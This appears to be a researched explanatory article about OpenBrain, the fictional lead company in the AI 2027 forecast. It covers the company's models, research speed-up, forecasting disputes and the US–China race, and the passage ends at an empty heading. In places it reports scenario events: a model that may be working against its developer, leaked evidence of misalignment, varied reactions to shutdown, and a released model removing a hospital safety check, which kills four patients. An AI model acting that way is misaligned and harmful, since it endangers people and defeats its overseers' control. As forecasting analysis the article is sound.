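# OpenBrain, the fictional AI company in the AI 2027 scenario

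## What OpenBrain is and which real companies it stands for

OpenBrain is the fictional American AI company that leads the field in *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025. The scenario follows AI development from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, when, in the story, machines come to outdo people at every mental task. In that time OpenBrain builds a series of models called Agent-0, Agent-1 and so on, using each one to speed up work on the next, and races a Chinese rival called DeepCent. It then has to decide whether to keep running a model that may be working against it, and the scenario has a different ending for each choice.

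Five people wrote the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who broke with the company in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Eli Lifland is a top-ranked competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the material to make it readable, but in *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander (2025) disclaimed any credit for the forecast. The scenario drew attention partly because of Kokotajlo's record. In a 2021 blog post, more than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted models that reason in written steps, US limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

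The team wrote AI 2027 in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and repeatedly asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing games in which participants act as governments, companies and AI systems) and on comments from more than 100 people. Through 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. They warn that their guesses become far less certain from 2027 on, when AI does much of the AI research in the story.

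The authors say they aimed for predictive accuracy and that the scenario is not a recommendation. They were less committed to the year in the title than many readers assumed. In a November 2025 note, they said that 2027 had been their modal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do) and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode is the most likely year, while the median is the year by which the chance reaches one half. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and 2028 a 15% chance, and spreads the rest thinly over the following decades, 2027 is the mode even though the forecaster thinks AGI will probably come later. Alexander had made a similar point at the launch. Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and the team kept the dates partly "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested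 treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events would probably move more slowly.

### A composite made mostly from OpenAI

AI 2027 uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, "to avoid singling out any one existing company", and places the other companies 3 to 9 months behind it. OpenBrain therefore stands for whichever American laboratory is ahead, and DeepCent stands for the leading Chinese one.

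*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) bases most of OpenBrain's practical details, such as its office, headcount and safety plan, on real firms. OpenBrain has about 3,000 employees in early 2026, and they work in San Francisco. The company trains its models to follow a "Spec", a written statement of goals and rules. According to a footnote, OpenAI uses this word, and Anthropic calls its own document a constitution. Another footnote defines OpenBrain's alignment team, which tries to give the models the goals the company intends, as whoever is working on the problems of OpenAI's former Superalignment team.

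The plan this team follows in April 2027 also comes from OpenAI. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever set it out in 2023, when they led Superalignment. They planned to align a model good enough to speed up safety research, check and monitor it, and then have it help align its successor. By June 2027, OpenBrain has a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

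Most of OpenBrain's features come from OpenAI. The chart of training runs that introduces OpenBrain starts with OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 and continues to OpenBrain's Agent-1, as if one company had made all three.

### The investor-pitch reading

This resemblance is the basis of a hostile reading from August 2025, which treats OpenBrain as a thinly disguised OpenAI and the scenario as, in effect, a pitch to OpenAI's investors. OpenAI took in $3.7 billion in 2024, lost about $5 billion, and was trying to raise $40 billion. On this reading, chatbot subscriptions would not obviously repay that investment, because strong competitors were holding prices down, but a research lead that turned into vastly more valuable products within a few years would. OpenBrain gets such a lead in the scenario, and a dashboard beside the text shows it valued at about $8 trillion in October 2027.

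The suspicion is that people can leave a company over one disagreement and still hold the rest of its assumptions. This doesn't require bad faith. Kokotajlo is known for refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, so deliberate promotion is hard to believe.

Defenders of the scenario answer that the plot would work with any other laboratory in the lead. This seems right for the basic mechanism, since any company whose models speed up its own research could set off the same chain of events. It is less convincing for the company's conduct. OpenBrain sells Agent-1, and later a cheaper version of Agent-3, to the public, whereas Google, for instance, might well keep a much better model in-house to improve its many products. Critics are wrong, however, to call DeepCent OpenBrain's only competitor in the story. Several rival models match Agent-0 in early 2026. In July 2027 the trailing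 American companies release systems close to the automated coder that OpenBrain had in January, and they lobby for regulation to slow OpenBrain down.

A forecast that suits investors can still be correct. Concern about motive is a reason to check the numbers, and some of them can now be checked.

### One leader or several

Another objection is that merging OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the others into one composite company hides how close they are in progress and how much they differ. Closeness matters because a company with a rival one month behind has much less room to pause than one with a comfortable lead. The companies stay close because researchers change employers, talk to friends at other companies and publish their work, and because spies steal secrets. OpenAI once had a clear lead and lost it. The scenario itself offers some support for this, since OpenBrain's staff go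 to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of its algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on by word of mouth.

The authors reply that they do not merge the laboratories in their exercises, and that they expect gaps to widen once the leader's models speed up its own research. A gap can widen in research progress without widening in calendar time. Suppose two companies are three months apart, and a certain model doubles the research speed of whoever has it. The leader gets the model first and does six months' worth of ordinary research in the three months before the follower gets it, so its lead in research doubles. But the follower now works at double speed too, and will reach the leader's present position in another three months, so it is still three months behind.

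This is roughly what happens to the American rivals in AI 2027. In July 2027 they are about six months behind, which is within the original range, but by then AI is speeding up OpenBrain's research about tenfold, so a six-month lead represents much more progress. For the calendar gap to grow as well, the leader would need another advantage, such as faster growth in computing power. It would also have to withhold its best model, because a rival that could buy access would get the speed-up before building such a model itself. OpenBrain withholds its best model from January 2027, when it decides not to release Agent-2.

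So the authors' reply is coherent, but it depends on secrecy and on leaks staying small. Kokotajlo later moved towards expecting a closer race, though he still thought it reasonable to guess that in a few years one company would lead by a couple of months.

### OpenBrain against the real companies

In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 2026) put the lead among the top American companies at 0 to 2 months, below the 3 to 9 months they had imagined in the scenario. It is not clear that the companies could be ranked in a single order, since they had focused on different things. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged overall progress on the scenario's numbers to be about 65% of the predicted pace, and later about 75%.

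Lifland and Kokotajlo used OpenAI as the stand-in for OpenBrain when they graded the scenario's financial forecasts. OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation rose more slowly than forecast. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out and $500 billion about six months later, in October 2025, but the scenario had placed that level in June, after about two months. AI 2027 also had OpenBrain reaching $1 trillion during 2025, and OpenAI came nowhere near that. For coding skill, the best score that Lifland and Kokotajlo found in mid-2025 belonged to Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, so even in their own grading more than one company was at the frontier.

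Since then, real AI companies' revenue has overtaken OpenBrain's, which the scenario puts at $35 billion in 2026. In late November, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put Anthropic's revenue at a rate of $81 billion a year and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. These are rates, not totals for the year, so the comparison overstates the real companies' lead. But if OpenAI's rate climbed smoothly from $20 billion to $70 billion over 2026, it would have taken in something like $40 billion that year, still more than OpenBrain. Both companies' valuations had also passed $1 trillion by then, reaching about $1.2 trillion for Anthropic and $1.25 trillion for OpenAI.

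Having two leading companies fits awkwardly with the idea of a single leader. Parekh gave the two companies' models the same score, 174, and called the contest neck and neck. Eight days later, in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) also counted two contenders, but the second was Google. Pejic saw OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap", the danger of having to sell new shares for less than earlier investors paid. CFi.CN's *Anthropic IPO后AI赛道变双雄争霸* (2026), a Chinese report that reaches the same conclusion, says that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models, and that Google has the advantage of owning its chips, cloud service and office software.

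Other measures produce different results. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that on 30 November, for the first time in 2026, customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. However, one day on one platform is weak evidence about the whole industry.

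No company in this group looks like OpenBrain. Anthropic comes closest on revenue, but these figures don't suggest that any company is half a year ahead of the rest. The main reason for caution is that OpenBrain's lead consists largely of unreleased models, which revenue and public scores can't measure directly. A company several months ahead in private might look level with its rivals from outside, at least for a while.

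### What changes when the lead is one month

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026) is a variation on AI 2027 with a closer race. Steven Veld wrote it, with Lifland and Kokotajlo heavily involved in its choices. OpenBrain still leads going into 2027, but by only one month over two fictional American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs.

Veld expects a close race to make each company more reluctant to slow down. It would also push them to sell powerful models sooner, because they need revenue and investment to keep building. And it would produce a wider variety of advanced models, making it more likely both that at least one is aligned and that at least one is misaligned, with goals its developer did not intend.

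In the story, early release matters most. NeuroMorph releases a model that updates the software of a hospital network's medication system and removes a rarely used safety check to make it faster. Four intensive-care patients die. The public is already angry about lost jobs, and the deaths lead to protests, federal staff inside the companies, and money for safety research. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%, compared with 7% at Elaris and 3% at OpenBrain. The fiercer race does surprisingly little damage by comparison. Veld attributes this to the fact that OpenBrain already devotes only 3% to alignment in AI 2027, which left little to cut.

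OpenBrain fares very differently here than in AI 2027. Evidence that its best model is misaligned leaks in October 2027, and NeuroMorph and Elaris respond by merging. The President then forces OpenBrain to sell most of its computing power to the merged company, whose model looks more trustworthy. In AI 2027, the government has no comparable American company to turn to, and OpenBrain remains central to both endings.

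Not all of this is due to the shorter lead, because Veld also changed how OpenBrain's model reacts to a shutdown, and made alignment slightly easier and the government somewhat more competent. He admits that Elaris succeeds at alignment partly because he is more optimistic about the problem than the rest of the team. Kokotajlo found the events a bit too fast and optimistic, but took them seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's exercises. Veld was surprised by how similar his ending was to the slowdown ending of AI 2027.

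The variation captures how close the companies are better than how they differ. Elaris is somewhat distinct, since its selling point is reliability. It therefore keeps its models' reasoning readable for longer than OpenBrain does, and falls behind as a result. But all three companies are fictional. One reader suggested writing separate scenarios with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or Meta in the lead instead, arguing that each has behaved differently so far and would probably continue to.

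## How OpenBrain turns computing power into faster research

OpenBrain plans to have each model help build the next one. It uses its computing power to train a model, and copies of that model write code and run experiments that reveal better training methods. OpenBrain then uses those methods to train a stronger model, which does research faster than its predecessor. From late 2025, the company focuses on models that are good at AI research, because automating more of this loop lets it progress faster.

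The loop needs an enormous amount of hardware. In late 2025 of AI 2027, OpenBrain has a network of datacentres equal to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, the scenario's unit of computing capacity. The network has cost $100 billion so far and draws 2 gigawatts of power. The scenario measures training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Agent-0, OpenBrain's latest public model at that point, took 10²⁷. Once the new datacentres are running, they could train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP in 150 days. The scenario describes this as a thousand times more than GPT-4, but its own figures give 500 times. The forecast is reasonable for that much hardware. An H100 does very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 2.5 million of them running at full speed for 150 days would do about 3 × 10²⁸, and reaching 10²⁸ would require about a third of this to go into useful training.

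### From Agent-0 to Agent-4

Agent-1 is the first model that OpenBrain builds mainly to help with research. It is good at this because OpenBrain trains it to do this, has its own large codebase to train it on, and can check automatically whether a program works. On well-defined research engineering tasks, it matches top experts who have eight hours to work. But it is bad at long tasks, and AI 2027 compares it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management.

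In January 2027, OpenBrain trains Agent-2 continuously, updating it each day on data generated by the previous day's version. The company also spends about $4 billion a year paying the equivalent of 20,000 full-time workers to record themselves solving long tasks. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and carrying out experiments. It is much weaker at choosing which experiments are worth running ("research taste"), where it matches the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists. Each researcher now manages a team of AIs.

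In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain make the advances that produce Agent-3. One of these advances is iterated distillation and amplification. A model puts a lot of effort into a hard problem, OpenBrain trains it to reach the same answer quickly, and the improved model then starts on harder problems. Agent-3 is a superhuman coder, which means it can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply. By June, most of OpenBrain's human researchers can't usefully contribute. The best still can, but when they suggest an idea, they often learn that the AIs tested it three weeks earlier and found it unpromising.

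A single copy of Agent-4, which arrives in September, is better at AI research than any human even when it runs at human speed. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, so each copy does about a year's worth of human thinking every week.

### What a multiplier of 4 or 50 means

The AI R&D progress multiplier is the scenario's measure of how many times faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 3, a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic research takes four months, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish.

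The multiplier leaves out growth in computing power. The authors estimate that better algorithms and more computing power have each supplied about half of past AI progress. If AI speeds up only the algorithmic half, then

overall speed = 0.5 × multiplier + 0.5

where the last term is computing power growing at its usual rate.

| Time in the scenario | OpenBrain's best model | Progress multiplier | Overall speed by the formula |
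|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | 5.5 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | 13 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | 25.5 |

The scenario rounds the overall speeds for multipliers of 4 and 10 to 2 and 5. The formula is crude, and at low multipliers its result depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. If computing power grew at half its usual rate, the last term would fall to 0.25. This would cancel the whole gain from AI at a multiplier of 1.5 but would hardly change the result at 50.

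A high multiplier also gets research to its limits sooner, but it doesn't raise those limits. If human researchers would have exhausted the good ideas in ten years, a company with a multiplier of 50 would exhaust them in about ten weeks. OpenBrain is in a similar position in September 2027, when it is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week and will soon reach the limits of what Agent-4's design allows.

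### Why 200,000 copies bring only a factor of 4

In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which it considers equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million working at normal speed. A year earlier the company had about 3,000 employees. The copies use only 6% of OpenBrain's computing power. Even with this workforce, algorithmic progress is only four times faster than it would be without AI.

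The main constraint is the supply of chips for experiments. If a test needs 10,000 chips for a week, faster coding doesn't shorten that week, and OpenBrain can't run many more such tests at once without more chips. Extra coding labour also has diminishing returns, because engineers tend to write the most useful programs first. Someone still has to choose the experiments, and Agent-3 is worse at that than at coding.

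Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. At Anthropic, for example, Claude was writing so much of the company's code by June 2026 that human review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives a simple case. If non-coding work takes half of everyone's time, and each piece of code needs its share of that work, even free, instant coding can at most double output.

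By the same reasoning, a factor of 4 requires coding to have taken up three quarters of the time. That share looks high, although abundant coding labour could also reduce the computing power that experiments need, for instance by catching bugs before a large run starts. AI 2027 calls 4 an "uncertain best guess", which seems fair.

Nobody knows very well how much AI progress speeds up when staff work faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares three estimates of how much faster staff would have to work for overall AI progress to double. The author guesses about 5 times, and the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8. Anthropic's answer was roughly ten times the speed-up it had observed, or something like 40 times. Because these estimates differ so much, measuring how much faster engineers work is little help in estimating how much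 faster AI improves.

### The dispute over the superhuman coder's date

What OpenBrain does after March 2027 depends on its having a superhuman coder by then. AI 2027 bases this date partly on time horizons, a measure that METR developed. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, such as 80%, measured by how long the tasks take humans.

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a critique of the forecasting model. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, which makes the time horizon reach infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings take a total of 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

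This makes the forecast strangely insensitive to how good AI is at the start. If a superhuman coder is 16 doublings away, this curve reaches it in about 41 months. If today's models were a thousand times worse, it would be 26 doublings away, and the curve would reach it in about 47 months, only half a year later. With a constant doubling time of five months, the same handicap would add more than four years. titotal argued that the authors had given little evidence for such an influential assumption, and that a graph they had shared did not match their model.

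In reply, the authors accepted some of the corrections and revised the model, but they defended the accelerating curve. An AI that can do tasks of any length has an infinite time horizon, so if anyone builds one, growth in the time horizon must at some point become faster than exponential. This is a good argument that the curve bends somewhere, but it doesn't establish that the bend had begun by 2025 or how sharp it is, and the forecast date depends on both.

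The forecast looks less accurate when judged by the faulty graph than by the original model. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it, measured time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. The model put the arrival of the superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

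### The authors' newer forecasts

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published its latest forecasts, which are for a slightly weaker milestone called the Automated Coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project admitted that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a guide to this milestone, since nobody knows what horizon it requires. It added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, meaning how much faster engineers work with AI.

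Coding uplift is their favourite measure, and the simple version of the forecast needs three numbers. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that AI made engineers 2 times as fast in August 2026, that the excess over 1 doubles every 5 months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of roughly May 2028. The result depends a good deal on the first number. If uplift in August 2026 was 1.2, near the top of what METR found in a study it thought was biased low, the same calculation gives about May 2029.

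The doubling time rests partly on Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo allowed for some overestimation and chose a slower rate than the surveys imply. That caution seems warranted, because METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, given its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

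All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is limited evidence, though, because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the update, thought the model was overconfident and put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60%, down from the model's 70%. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

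Another change to the takeoff model is that a better algorithm now speeds up research only after a company has trained an AI with it. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely, and it applies to OpenBrain, whose AIs find improvements faster than the company can retrain them.

### The pace so far

The authors raised their overall grade from 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace, then changed it to a range of 70–90% in August 2026. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

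Computing power was mostly on schedule, except possibly for the size of the largest training run. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no leading company had trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. AI's contribution to research was clearly behind schedule. They had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so their figure for the end of that year was about what they had originally assumed for the beginning. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from a starting estimate that was too high, which makes it weaker evidence of how quickly AI's contribution has grown since.

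### The evidence from late 2026

In the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and about 2 for the latest version of Agent-1 by January 2027. Measuring a real company's multiplier would require knowing how fast it would be improving its algorithms without AI. Nobody can observe that, so the published figures measure other things.

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, which found that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from internal records into 542 groups and subgroups. Claude then looked into how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. More than 90% of the work was at least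 a collaboration with AI, but none was fully autonomous. In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work.

This figure measures the share of work that Claude led, not how much faster research became. If those tasks took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the other tasks, or smaller, because the tasks that Claude leads still take time and computing power.

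METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to what the scenario describes. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and compared recent progress with that from March 2024 to October 2025, using an index of many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they found progress 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when they included models from all developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. Outsiders can't check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

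METR's figure covers all progress, including the part that comes from computing power, so it needs converting with the scenario's formula before it can be compared with OpenBrain's multiplier. If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it would account for an increase in overall speed from 1 to 1.72, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 2.4. Starting from 1.4 instead gives about 1.6. The higher multiplier would put Anthropic ahead of OpenBrain in late 2026, and the lower one would put it roughly level. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses the higher figure and concludes that events are several months ahead of AI 2027. This is possible, but the conversion is rough, the benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and the earlier period already included some help from AI.

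The cause is also in dispute. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed that year, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak then to be the reason. Anthropic showed no such jump then but had its own in late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit later. METR itself thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's multiplier could be close to 1 even though its models are improving twice as fast.

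*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. This doesn't mean that real AI research has reached OpenBrain's multiplier of 7, because more computing power lowers loss as well as better algorithms do, and a fall in loss doesn't show whether people or AIs found the improvements. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

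A backlog of human research and unused computing power could explain the drop. The pseudonymous gw (2026) observes in *gw's Shortform* that the drop begins at about the time of an OpenAI model codenamed Spud, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training, and once it solved the problem, it could have worked through the backlog quickly. The curve would then flatten again when the backlog ran out, whereas AI-driven research could keep it steep.

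Broader measures of capability show no matching break. METR hypothesised on 5 December that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures a model's performance on one small piece of text at a time, so a model could get much better at each piece without improving as much at problems that take thousands of them.

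## The race with DeepCent and OpenBrain's dealings with Washington

DeepCent is good at AI research but short of chips. In AI 2027, American export controls have left China with about 12% of the world's AI computing power by mid-2026, and DeepCent's models are six months behind OpenBrain's. China has the equivalent of 3 million H100s, twice as many as a year earlier. The AI Futures Project assumes that 800,000 of the additional 1.5 million come from Huawei chips, 450,000 from smuggled Nvidia chips and 250,000 from legal imports.

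China's leader distrusts software companies and would rather build up manufacturing, but he gives in to officials who warn that the country is falling behind. He orders the laboratories to share what they know, and over the next year their best researchers join a group led by DeepCent. The state also builds a protected site for DeepCent at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends more than 80% of China's new AI chips there.

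Chinese intelligence plans to steal one of OpenBrain's models. It expects to succeed only once, because OpenBrain will tighten its security afterwards, so it must choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model. In February 2027 it steals the weights of Agent-2. The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has cut the Tianwan site off from outside networks. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

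The theft gives DeepCent a model that has tripled the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. DeepCent still can't keep up, mainly because it has about half as much computing power. By August, China has 10% of the world's AI computing power, OpenBrain has 20%, and all American companies combined have 70%. China has nearly three times as many chips as in mid-2026, but its share has shrunk because the rest of the world has added them faster. DeepCent is two months behind, with a progress multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25.

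### What a two-month lead is worth

These figures are consistent, since OpenBrain's own multiplier was 10 in June. Between June and August, OpenBrain worked at 10 to 25 times normal speed and did 20 to 50 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic research. If OpenBrain stopped in August, DeepCent could catch up in two to five months, or sooner if its research kept speeding up.

The race with DeepCent makes it very hard for OpenBrain to stop. Finding out whether a model is safe could easily take a few months, and by then DeepCent might be ahead. American officials also worry that a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent defenceless against cyberattacks, and to them a pause looks like surrender. The danger of pausing is easy to picture, whereas signs of misalignment are ambiguous, so the company and the government tend to explain those signs away.

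AI 2027 draws this lesson in its own summary, and adds that the theft increases the pressure by shortening the American lead. If this is right, better security is also a safety measure, because a company that keeps its lead has time for a longer pause.

China wants an arms control treaty that would bind both countries because it fears losing the race, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere. US officials study the idea. Large datacentres are hard to hide, and compliance checks could build on those in nuclear treaties. But America is ahead, so it has less reason to sign, and the officials would rather increase its lead. Meanwhile, the Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese datacentres, and hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80% of America's AI chips.

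### The real gap between American and Chinese models

Six months was a good guess for the gap between Chinese and American models in mid-2026. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The security company Recorded Future (2025) had put the gap at three to six months in May 2025.

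Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend heavily on the choice of tests. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. It estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, treating the chance of success as dependent only on the difference between them. On this measure DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own choice of tests had suggested two months. On GPQA, a public set of hard science questions, the model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 44% and 78%. A small difference in score can represent many months of progress, which is a reason for caution about the 2.7% gap that Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports from Stanford's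 AI Index.

Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the think tank American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up.

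That seems too strong. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found the model significantly worse at hacking than the best recent models. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz estimated that it was at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six, and noted that each month now brings more progress than it used to. So the real gap was probably between four and eight months at the point where the scenario has DeepCent six months behind.

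These figures again leave out unreleased models, so the gap inside the companies may be longer. For instance, Anthropic showed its Mythos model to a select group before releasing Fable, a version with more safeguards, for general use (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

### Chips, copying and a Chinese merger

DeepCent's main handicap is a shortage of chips, but real Chinese companies have stayed close with surprisingly little computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released three months earlier, is about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it labels speculative. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150, so Moonshot came fairly close with roughly a sixteenth of the training compute. This comparison doesn't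 show that chips are unimportant, because following takes fewer resources than leading and the figures leave out the compute that companies use for experiments.

Copying could be part of the explanation. A company can train its model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. Mowshowitz considers Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled", and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may be why the model is weak at hacking. DW (2026) reports accusations of intellectual property theft and asks whether they could push US-Chinese tensions into a crisis.

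Distillation gives a rival much less than stealing the weights would. It requires access to the original model and produces an imitation that may be poor at anything the collected answers didn't cover. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, so China has to steal it. Real American companies sell access to most of their strongest models, so rivals have less need to steal them. If these companies began holding models back as OpenBrain does, distillation would become harder, but rivals would have more reason to steal the weights.

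American chip policy has also been less consistent than in the scenario, where the White House tightens its restrictions in August 2027. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, complained in June 2026 that the administration favoured exporting advanced chips to China while barring allies from America's best models. Large legal sales would let China increase its computing power without relying on smugglers.

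In July 2026, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI were still domestic rivals, so China's laboratories did not look like a single national project. All three also regularly published their model weights for anyone to download. This is almost the opposite of what DeepCent does at Tianwan. However, the fictional merger takes until about mid-2027, so there was still time for a real one.

### Whether Beijing is in this race

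The critic SE Gyges sees DeepCent as only a foil for OpenBrain. Specialists on China question stories of this kind for another reason, that Beijing may have a different goal. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen argues that American talk of an "AI race" obscures China's focus on getting AI into wide use rather than having the most capable model.

In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, ChinAI argues that earlier general-purpose technologies took a long time to add to national power because businesses and armies had to reorganise first. If AI takes ten years or more to do so, a few months' lead matters little, and chip controls could backfire by pushing China to build its own supply. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin questions Washington's assumption that the first country to reach AGI would win a permanent advantage.

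AI 2027 contains a partial answer. Its Chinese leader starts out with priorities much like the ones Chen describes, and changes his mind only when the race becomes hard to ignore. Whether a real leader would do the same is guesswork. The officials in the story most fear cyberwarfare, which a small unit could carry out without first reorganising the economy. Slow diffusion is therefore a better objection to forecasts of sudden economic growth than to fears of a sudden attack. The main disagreement is about whether AI will soon speed up its own development as much as it does at OpenBrain. If it won't, pausing for a few months would have little downside.

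*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, which looked mainly at the days after publication, found that many reports left out China, DeepCent and the race. Chinese readers may therefore have had little chance to object to those parts at first.

### OpenBrain's ties to the government

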